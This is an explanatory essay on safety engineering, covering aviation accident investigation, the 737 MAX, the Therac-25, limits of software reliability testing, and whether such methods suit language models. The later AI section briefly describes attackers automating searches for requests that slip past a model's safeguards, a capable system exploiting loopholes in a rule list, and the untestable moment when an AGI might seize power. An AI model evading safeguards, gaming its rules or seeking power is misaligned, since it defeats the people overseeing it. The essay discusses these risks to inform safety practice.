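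Investigators depend heavily on two recorders. One stores data such as speed, height and control movements, and the other records voices and sounds in the cockpit. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had worked on the Comet losses, built an early flight recorder in the 1950s. In 2025 the board extracted information from 529 vehicle recorders and other devices. But when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in January 2024, the voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off.

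The board has only about 400 employees, so it invites organisations with useful knowledge, such as the airline, the aircraft maker and the pilots' union, to become parties to an investigation. The FAA is automatically a party. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that parties may send technical experts but not lawyers. They help to gather and check the facts but do not take part in the analysis. They may submit their own proposed findings, which the board publishes. Under the rules that FindLaw reproduces, a party that withholds information can lose its party status.

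Parties to an investigation are often the companies that victims later sue. *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial*, by Kreindler, a law firm that represents crash victims, calls this a conflict of interest. The firm has its own interest in the matter, but the problem is real, because a manufacturer knows more about its product than anyone else and has reason to point investigators towards another cause. The board reduces this risk by keeping parties out of the analysis, though it still relies on them for much of the evidence. *Safety in the Skies*, by the research institute RAND, recommended strengthening the party system rather than abolishing it.

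The board's five members vote in public on the probable cause, a statement of what led to the accident and what contributed to it. The board does not decide who should pay, and courts cannot use its final report as evidence in a claim for damages. In the Alaska Airlines case, workers had removed four bolts that held the panel in place, and the aircraft left the factory without them. The board attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers adequately, and listed the FAA's ineffective oversight of Boeing as a contributing factor.

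### Confidential reports and crew training

Waiting for accidents to reveal hazards puts lives at risk. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

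The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which understood aviation but had no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Its analysts read each report, contact the sender if they need more detail, and then remove names and other identifying details. They publish the anonymous reports in a database and send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can act on them.

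A pilot who strays from an assigned height by mistake and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation from radar, though the FAA can still record it. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or people who are unqualified to fly, nor does it apply if the FAA has found that the pilot committed another violation in the previous five years.

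Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have now sent in more than two million reports. The reports can reveal a confusing chart or a badly placed switch, but not how often a problem occurs. If reports of a problem double, the problem may have become more common, or more people may have decided to report it.

Another accident changed how crews train. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members mentioned that fuel was running low but did not press the point strongly enough, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The NTSB recommended training captains to involve their crews and junior members to speak up. After a NASA workshop in 1979, United and other airlines developed what became crew resource management. Crews practise dividing the work and questioning the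 captain during realistic emergencies in a simulator, then review how they worked together.

In 1989 a United DC-10 lost all hydraulic power over Iowa, leaving its pilots without normal flight controls. The crew and an off-duty instructor steered by changing the power of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash-landing. The captain credited the crew's training in teamwork. His judgement matters, but it concerns only one accident. Trainers can measure improvements in teamwork in a simulator, but accidents are too rare to show how many the training has prevented.

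### Accident rates by decade

Boeing's accident records show that US and Canadian jet airliners had roughly 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, when few were flying. The rate was below two a decade later and around 0.1 by the early 2010s. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the risk to passengers worldwide by dividing deaths by the number of times people boarded a commercial flight.

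| Period | One death per | Deaths per million boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | 2.9 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings | 1.3 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings | 0.77 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings | 0.37 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings | 0.13 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings | 0.07 |

The risk fell by about 97% in 50 years. But the last period is short and ends before the Jeju Air crash of December 2024, which killed 179 people, and the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260.

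Credit for safer flying is hard to divide. Engines became more reliable, radar improved, and airlines trained crews in better simulators. After the TWA crash, the FAA began collecting reports and also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground. Both measures could have prevented similar accidents, and the worldwide totals don't show how much each contributed. The case for any one step depends more on the accidents it addressed. For example, Comets stopped breaking up once designers understood the cause.

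### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Modern regulators set a target for failures that could destroy an aircraft. Each such failure condition must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, or 10⁻⁹. They reached this figure by rough arithmetic. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of them due to failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft might have 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and shared the risk equally among them:

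10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The number 100 was assumed for convenience rather than counted. The target applies to each failure condition and not to the whole aircraft, which can also crash because of weather, maintenance or a pilot's mistake.

Nobody can confirm such a rate by testing. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Designers instead estimate how often each component fails, using tests and service records, and then calculate which combinations of failures would cause a disaster.

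Suppose an aircraft has two control units, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. Each then has about a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail on that flight is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Dividing by ten hours gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the target.

That result assumes that both units work at take-off. If the second unit is instead a backup whose failure nobody would notice between tests, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, then on average 500 hours will have passed since its last test. The chance that it has already failed is therefore about 500 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.5%. The rate of losing both units becomes about 10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 50 times the target. More frequent tests, or a warning light that shows when the backup has failed, would lower this rate.

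A common-cause failure can weaken the argument even more. If 1% of one unit's failures also disable the other unit, the rate of losing both from this cause alone is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the target. Designers therefore give backup systems separate power supplies and routes through the aircraft, and sometimes different designs. The DC-10 that crashed in Iowa had three hydraulic systems, but when one engine burst, it disabled all three. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. This method suits software poorly because a program does not wear out at a rate that engineers can look up.

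### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator cannot repeat all of a maker's work, so it lets people outside the agency do some of the checking. In the United States this began in February 1927 with 57 medical examiners for pilots. The Comet inquiry considered whether makers' inspectors should instead answer directly to the regulator. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, the court rejected the idea because the producer must be responsible for quality, and a second set of inspectors might add cost without adding safety. The FAA now authorises employees at companies such as Boeing to approve parts of their employer's designs on the agency's behalf.

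Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this arrangement can fail. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was very high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in this situation. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly.

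Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise such a malfunction in normal flight and respond within a few seconds, so its safety analysis did not class the malfunction as catastrophic and the one-in-a-billion target did not apply. But Boeing had not tested this assumption in a simulator with all the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, and it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing also made the software much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who judged its safety did not know this.

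In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar malfunction, killing 157. As with the Comet, authorities had allowed flights to continue, relying on an incomplete remedy.

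Delegation was only one cause. The FAA treated the MAX as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967, which limited how much of the aircraft it examined afresh. A government inspector might also have accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots. But the employees who checked the design for the FAA worked for Boeing, which wanted to avoid delays and extra pilot training, and the FAA lacked some of the information it needed to challenge them. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors, and the FAA let the aircraft return to service after 20 months on the ground. A December 2020 law required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over who does its delegated work.

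### Recommendations that the regulator can refuse

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It says that recipients carried out the recommended action for 82% of its more than 13,000 closed recommendations. This rate is high for a body that can only advise, but it excludes open recommendations and counts a small change to a manual the same as a costly new device in every airliner.

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Records already showed more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically near the airport. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to the airport without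 safeguards to keep the aircraft apart, and for failing to act on the data. The board made 50 recommendations to the FAA and others, according to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026).

In September 2026 the NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. The board uses this label when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or acts too slowly, so the FAA did not necessarily refuse all 11.

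The main dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots of a possible collision. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the crash and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had not agreed to require it. Its head, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that the agency could act alone but would prefer direction from Congress. The agency had meanwhile taken steps to keep helicopters and airliners apart and finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities. A Senate bill that the board praised for including its advice on ADS-B In fell one vote short in the House of Representatives. The House passed a rival bill in April by 396 votes to 10, but in September the victims' families were still asking Congress to finish the legislation.

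## Software: what testing can and cannot prove, 1980–2015

A program does not wear out the way a pump or a sensor does, so designers cannot look up how often it will fail. In the 1980s manufacturers began using software for jobs that mechanical safety devices had done, and it was unclear how much testing would justify this.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals installed 11 of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

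The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a target, and a filter evened out the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could kill the patient.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when something was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. A single programmer had developed the software over several years, starting from code for an older machine.

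In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a fault made the program miss any correction made after the first part of that time. One part of the program therefore moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the settings for X-rays. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of events.

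The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose reading that was much too low because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose, but later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months after the treatment.

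AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital began using the machine again on 7 April, and four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat what she had done, and they found that the malfunction depended on how fast she typed. AECL reproduced it only after Hager explained this.

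The last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press a button at one of those moments, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

AECL had several earlier chances to find the problem. After the first accident, in Georgia, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, and the company's engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machine and claimed the changes made it at least 100,000 times safer. When a Yakima patient developed a strange burn that December, the hospital staff did not believe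 the machine was responsible, partly because of that claim.

The figure had no sound basis, and neither did AECL's 1983 safety analysis. It left out programming errors and, without explanation, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion. US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, so most users did not hear about the early accidents.

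The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using a Therac-20 and edited the settings in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the machine's independent circuits kept the beam off. This is strong evidence that the lack of such circuits in the Tyler machine mattered more than the programming mistake.

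In February 1987, American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25. The company eventually added an independent sensor for the turntable and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. A consultant to the Ontario clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six accidents.

### The zero-failure bound

AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the Therac-25's software had been tested for 2,700 hours, by which he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even that much use without a failure would have proved very little.

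Suppose that a program fails on each test with probability p, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Testers therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If they see one failure and leave the program unchanged, they need about 4,700 tests in total.

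The same rule applies to hours of operation. After 2,700 hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one every 900 hours. To support a claim of less than one failure per billion hours, the target for catastrophic failures in aircraft, a program would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing. The program may fail far less often than the limit, or never, but testing alone cannot show this.

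The rule also assumes that the tests represent real use. Running one easy test 3,000 times counts as only one test, and someone who types slowly could test the Therac-25 for years without triggering the Tyler fault. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which uses difficult cases to find faults, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often users will see a failure. Testers can combine the two by running difficult cases more often than they occur in use, then giving those results proportionally less weight.

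In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish that flight-control software fails as rarely as once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would wait more than a million years on average to see a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

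Their argument is weaker for a system that rarely has to act. If a program handles one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 1.3 years of testing. An emergency shutdown system is therefore easier to test than a flight control system, which may handle ten inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what an observer believed beforehand. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who claims much more confidence after such a test must be relying on something other than the test, and must be able to justify it.

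### Removing faults one by one

Testers usually fix the faults they find, so a program should improve as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that often cause failures show up early. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

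In a 1984 study of IBM software, E. N. Adams found faults that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Such faults make a count of bugs a poor guide to reliability. If 10,000 customers ran a program all the time, one such fault would cause about two failures a year across all of them, but a tester with one computer would almost certainly never see it.

Adams asked whether customers should install corrections for faults they had not yet encountered. Installing a correction is also a risk, because it can introduce a new fault. He found that most of the benefit came from correcting a small number of frequent faults early. Once a program's users had together run it for hundreds of months, a typical customer did better to wait until a fault caused trouble before installing its correction.

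Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could measure a program's improvement and project it forward. They used data from an experiment on six programs, one of which failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trends continued, finding just the last fault that testers had to remove for a program to meet the aircraft target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The projection is optimistic because it assumes that every correction works. To be confident that the latest correction had not made the program worse, testers would have to run it for a long time without a failure.

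### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Another way to get around the limit is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voting device takes the majority answer. Ariane 5's two measuring units failed together because they ran identical software, and separately written programs might avoid this.

The potential gain is very large. Suppose that each of three programs fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is about

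3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²

A computer can run about three million tests on each program, and testers could then multiply the programs' failure rates to get a combined rate too low for any test to confirm directly. But this works only if the programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately by different people to the same specification fail independently. They ran 27 such programs on the same million inputs. On average, a program failed on only 0.07% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, at most about 170 inputs would have caused more than one program to fail. The actual number was so much higher that Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

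Programmers can make the same mistake without talking to each other, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they do so on one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). Both programs fail together a tenth as often as a single program fails, but 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

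Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that separately written versions improve reliability, but much less than they would if their failures were independent.

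All these experiments used programs that failed often enough to study. Much more reliable programs fail too rarely for anyone to check in the same way whether their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Testers could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the risk more than 300 times. Interest in N-version programming has since returned because language models have made extra versions easy to write, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

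### Judging the process

Regulators still had to decide whether to let aircraft with computerised controls fly. They could not measure such low failure rates, so they judged how carefully the developer had worked.

Aviation regulators rely on an industry document called DO-178 for aircraft software. Its 1992 version, DO-178B, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Developers have to do the most at the highest level, where a failure could destroy the aircraft. They must write down requirements, connect each one to the code that carries it out, and have other people check the work. They must also test that each condition in the program's decisions can affect the outcome by itself. For example, if an alarm should sound when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, testers make both conditions true and then change each one separately.

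DO-178B sets no target for the failure rate of software because, according to a draft, the available methods of estimating one were not reliable enough. The one-in-a-billion calculations for aircraft therefore leave out software faults, even when the aircraft depends on software to fly.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems in industry, combines failure targets with recommended working methods. The table shows the highest failure rate allowed at each of its four safety integrity levels, and how much failure-free testing would be needed to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

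| Level | Systems that act only when needed: failures per demand | Tests needed | Systems that run continuously: failures per hour | Running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Statistical testing can be practical at every safety integrity level for a system that acts only when needed, but it is hardly ever practical for one that runs continuously. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for validation at level 4, while acknowledging that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. For continuous systems, assessors mostly have to rely on evidence about the developer's methods.

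Littlewood and Strigini objected that this evidence does not measure the product. If a method has produced ten systems and all of them met their targets, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance that the next one will too at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That leaves a one-in-12 chance that it will miss its target, which is a poor basis for claiming one failure in a billion hours. In practice the evidence is usually weaker, because few developers can show that their earlier systems met such targets.

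Progress on this was slow. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about how much reliability could be claimed for a system at a given level. They also complained that nobody was recording how often properties that developers had "proved" turned out to be false. Meanwhile, the targets had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B.

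Certifiers can reply that good methods prevent many faults and that no better option exists for a flight control system. Littlewood and Strigini accept that it is reasonable in principle to recommend stricter methods for more dangerous systems. Air travel also became much safer while airliners came to depend on software. That record is evidence for aviation's safety system as a whole, but it can't show how much DO-178 contributed.

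A program can also follow its specification and still cause an accident. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that almost all accidents involving software come from mistakes in the requirements rather than in the code, so the Therac-25, which had coding errors, was unusual. MCAS, for example, pushed the plane's nose down because Boeing had designed the software to respond to a single sensor. Standards that concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements will miss this kind of mistake. Leveson also warns that companies may do less for safety once they feel they have fulfilled their duty by following a standard.

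Leveson disagrees with Littlewood and Strigini about using probabilities to judge software safety. She thinks nobody can calculate the probability of a serious software accident, and that trying to do so makes managers complacent, as it did at AECL. She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify and excludes predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the navy was losing a submarine about every three years. By 2017, no submarine in the programme had sunk. Littlewood and Strigini answer that choosing between two sets of safety practices already means judging which one makes accidents less likely. They would state that judgement as a probability, along with how much confidence it deserves. The navy's record doesn't settle the dispute, because the programme changed many things besides the use of probabilities.

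Both sides would avoid making safety depend on one complex program. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a separate, simpler safety system, which is easier to check. They cite British nuclear guidance that nobody should assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check a failure rate that low with about 30,000 tests. Faster computers have made long test runs cheaper, but the result then depends more on whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the oracle detects every failure.

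Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that where reliability can be measured, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Britain's Ministry of Defence moved towards asking contractors to argue, with evidence, that the particular system they delivered was reliable enough.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

Certification also depends on who checks the developer's work. In *Certification and Evaluation* (2009), the security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria considered the effects of letting developers choose their own evaluator. A developer who mainly wants the certificate has good reason to pick the most lenient one.

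Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for judging the security of computer products, the maker normally pays an approved laboratory to evaluate its product. A strict laboratory may find more problems, which cost the maker time and money to fix. But the buyer sees the same certificate whichever laboratory did the work, so a strict laboratory gains little from its extra care and may lose customers. Even if most laboratories would reject a product, its maker can go to one that would approve it.

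Steamboat owners had a similar advantage under the 1838 Act, when they paid the inspectors who passed their boilers. Underwriters Laboratories was first funded by insurers, who lost money if a dangerous product passed. A software scheme could likewise let an insurer choose the evaluator, or a regulator could assign one at random.

Anderson and Fuloria explain why evaluators might become lenient, but not how lenient they are. A regulator could measure this by sending the same product, with known faults, to several laboratories and comparing what they find.

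## Do the older methods carry over to language models? The argument since 2020

Companies and governments began putting chatbots on their websites before agreeing on how to test them. Two early failures, one at an airline and one at a city government, involved mistakes that ordinary product checks could have caught.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking flights between Vancouver and Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot answered that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline then refused a refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot's answer contained a link to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, found that the airline had not taken reasonable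 care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers, but the tribunal held that it was responsible for them because the chatbot was part of its website, like any other page.

Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ruling is therefore poor evidence of how language models fail, though it does show that existing law can hold a company to its chatbot's answers. Whatever the technology, a reviewer who followed the link in the chatbot's answer would have found that the linked page contradicted it.

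New York City's chatbot did use a language model. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions using information from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. In March 2024 the news outlet The Markup reported that the chatbot told users that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. The chatbot also told users that landlords could turn away tenants on rental assistance. The news site Quartz pointed out that the city's website described this as illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

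Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online while staff worked on it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes a new warning on the page telling users not to treat its answers as professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, after a new mayor called it unusable. Its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

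An ordinary release test would have begun with questions whose answers the city already knew. If a chatbot gets 10% of such questions wrong, a test of 30 has about a 96% chance of exposing at least one mistake (1 − 0.9³⁰). Testers should also repeat each question, because answers vary. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly one time in five, asking it ten times instead of once cuts the chance of missing the problem from 80% to about 11%. A careful product team would also decide before the launch how many errors would stop the launch, and who could withdraw the product afterwards. These steps would probably have caught the mistakes about tips and cash, though they would not guarantee a correct answer to every question about city law.

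### Six assumptions

It is less clear how well the older methods work beyond such simple checks. Boiler codes, aircraft certificates and software standards rest on assumptions about the product. Language models fit at least six of these assumptions poorly, as earlier technologies often did.

Engineers usually start from a written specification. A bridge must carry a given load, and a sensor must measure a quantity within a given error. Developers write long documents about how a chatbot should handle medical questions or requests for weapons, but nobody can write down every answer it should give. Much ordinary software has no complete specification either, and Boeing's specification for MCAS was wrong. A narrow product is easier to specify. New York City's laws served as a kind of specification for its chatbot, although the language model inside it had none.

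Testers also want to know what inputs a product will face. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible requests of 100 tokens. Nobody could test them all, but nobody could test every input to a conventional program that takes two 64-bit numbers either, since there are about 3 × 10³⁸. The conventional program's developers can often show that many inputs follow the same path through the code, so one test can stand for many. This is harder to show for a language model, because rewording a question may change the answer. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns.

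When a conventional program fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty instruction and change it. A language model's mistake may come from billions of numbers acting together, and training that corrects one answer can change others. Faults in older software could also be hard to find and remove. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Therac-25's malfunction, and corrections to IBM's software sometimes introduced new faults. Some faults in trained models can be traced. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Investigators could identify this fault because the input had a name, but the numbers inside a language model have no labels.

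Certification assumes that the product on sale is the one that passed. A lawyer asked New York's chatbot whether tenants could withhold rent if their landlord did not make repairs, and it answered no. When The Markup asked the same question twice in the same words, both answers were very different from the one the lawyer received, and its reporters suspected that the city was changing the chatbot. A company that rents a model over the internet may also find that its supplier has changed it. Software makers have long handled frequent changes by numbering each version and repeating the tests that a change might affect. Further training might affect any of a language model's answers, so testers cannot safely repeat only some of the tests.

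Thousands of companies may depend on one language model, so a single fault can affect them all at once, whereas a boiler explosion leaves boilers in other towns intact. Suppose that 1,000 companies use separate programs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day. On average, one company has a failure each day. If they all depend on one model with the same chance of failing, they all fail together about once in 1,000 days, and none has a working substitute. Shared faults existed before AI. All the early Comet airliners had the same weakness, and a bad update to a widely used security program once stopped computers around the world, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026).

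Boilers had careless operators, but language models also have attackers looking for their weaknesses. Suppose one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards. An ordinary user would probably never send one. An attacker whose program sends 100,000 random requests a day would find one in about ten days on average, and could then reuse it or share it. An attacker who learns from each reply would be faster. Software companies have faced attackers for decades and have learned to limit what each program can reach. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) recommends surrounding language models with other protective systems, and not using them for some jobs.

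Each of these six difficulties has a precedent, but few earlier products had all of them at once. This fits Zhao's view that reliability concepts still apply to language models, but that modelling becomes harder.

### Achiam's specification and Byrnes's reply

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. In 2021 he criticised people who, like him, worry that AI could cause human extinction. He wrote on Twitter that their wholesale rejection of these practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable there.

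In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes explains why he disagrees. Byrnes is a physicist who turned to AI safety research in 2021. He had worked at an engineering company where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself.

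In his description, high-reliability engineers know exactly what a device should do and what conditions it will meet. They also predict its performance from the properties of its parts, then use tests to check whether they understand it. Suppose they expect a bracket to vibrate most strongly at 200 cycles per second, but in the laboratory it does so at 170. The bracket may survive the test, but the engineers now know that their calculations are wrong and cannot rely on them for conditions they cannot test. The solar sensor worked on its first trip through the Sun's atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it beforehand.

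Byrnes rejects the idea of specifying an AGI's behaviour in the same way. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. Similarly, an AGI would be valuable because it could do things its owners had not thought of. Byrnes also doubts that a list of prohibitions would help. A capable system that obeyed only the letter of the list would find loopholes, however long the list was. If developers could make a system obey the spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. He thinks nobody knows how to achieve either kind of obedience reliably.

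But he accepts the engineering practices and calls them the bare minimum for making something work the first time in a very new situation. Developers can test an AGI safely in some ways, but they cannot rehearse the moment when it first has a real chance to seize power. He suggests that the specification would have to describe the system's motives rather than its actions, and admits that he does not know how to write or test such a specification. He directs his criticism at OpenAI and its competitors, which he thinks lack the ability, the culture and mostly even the desire to work this way.

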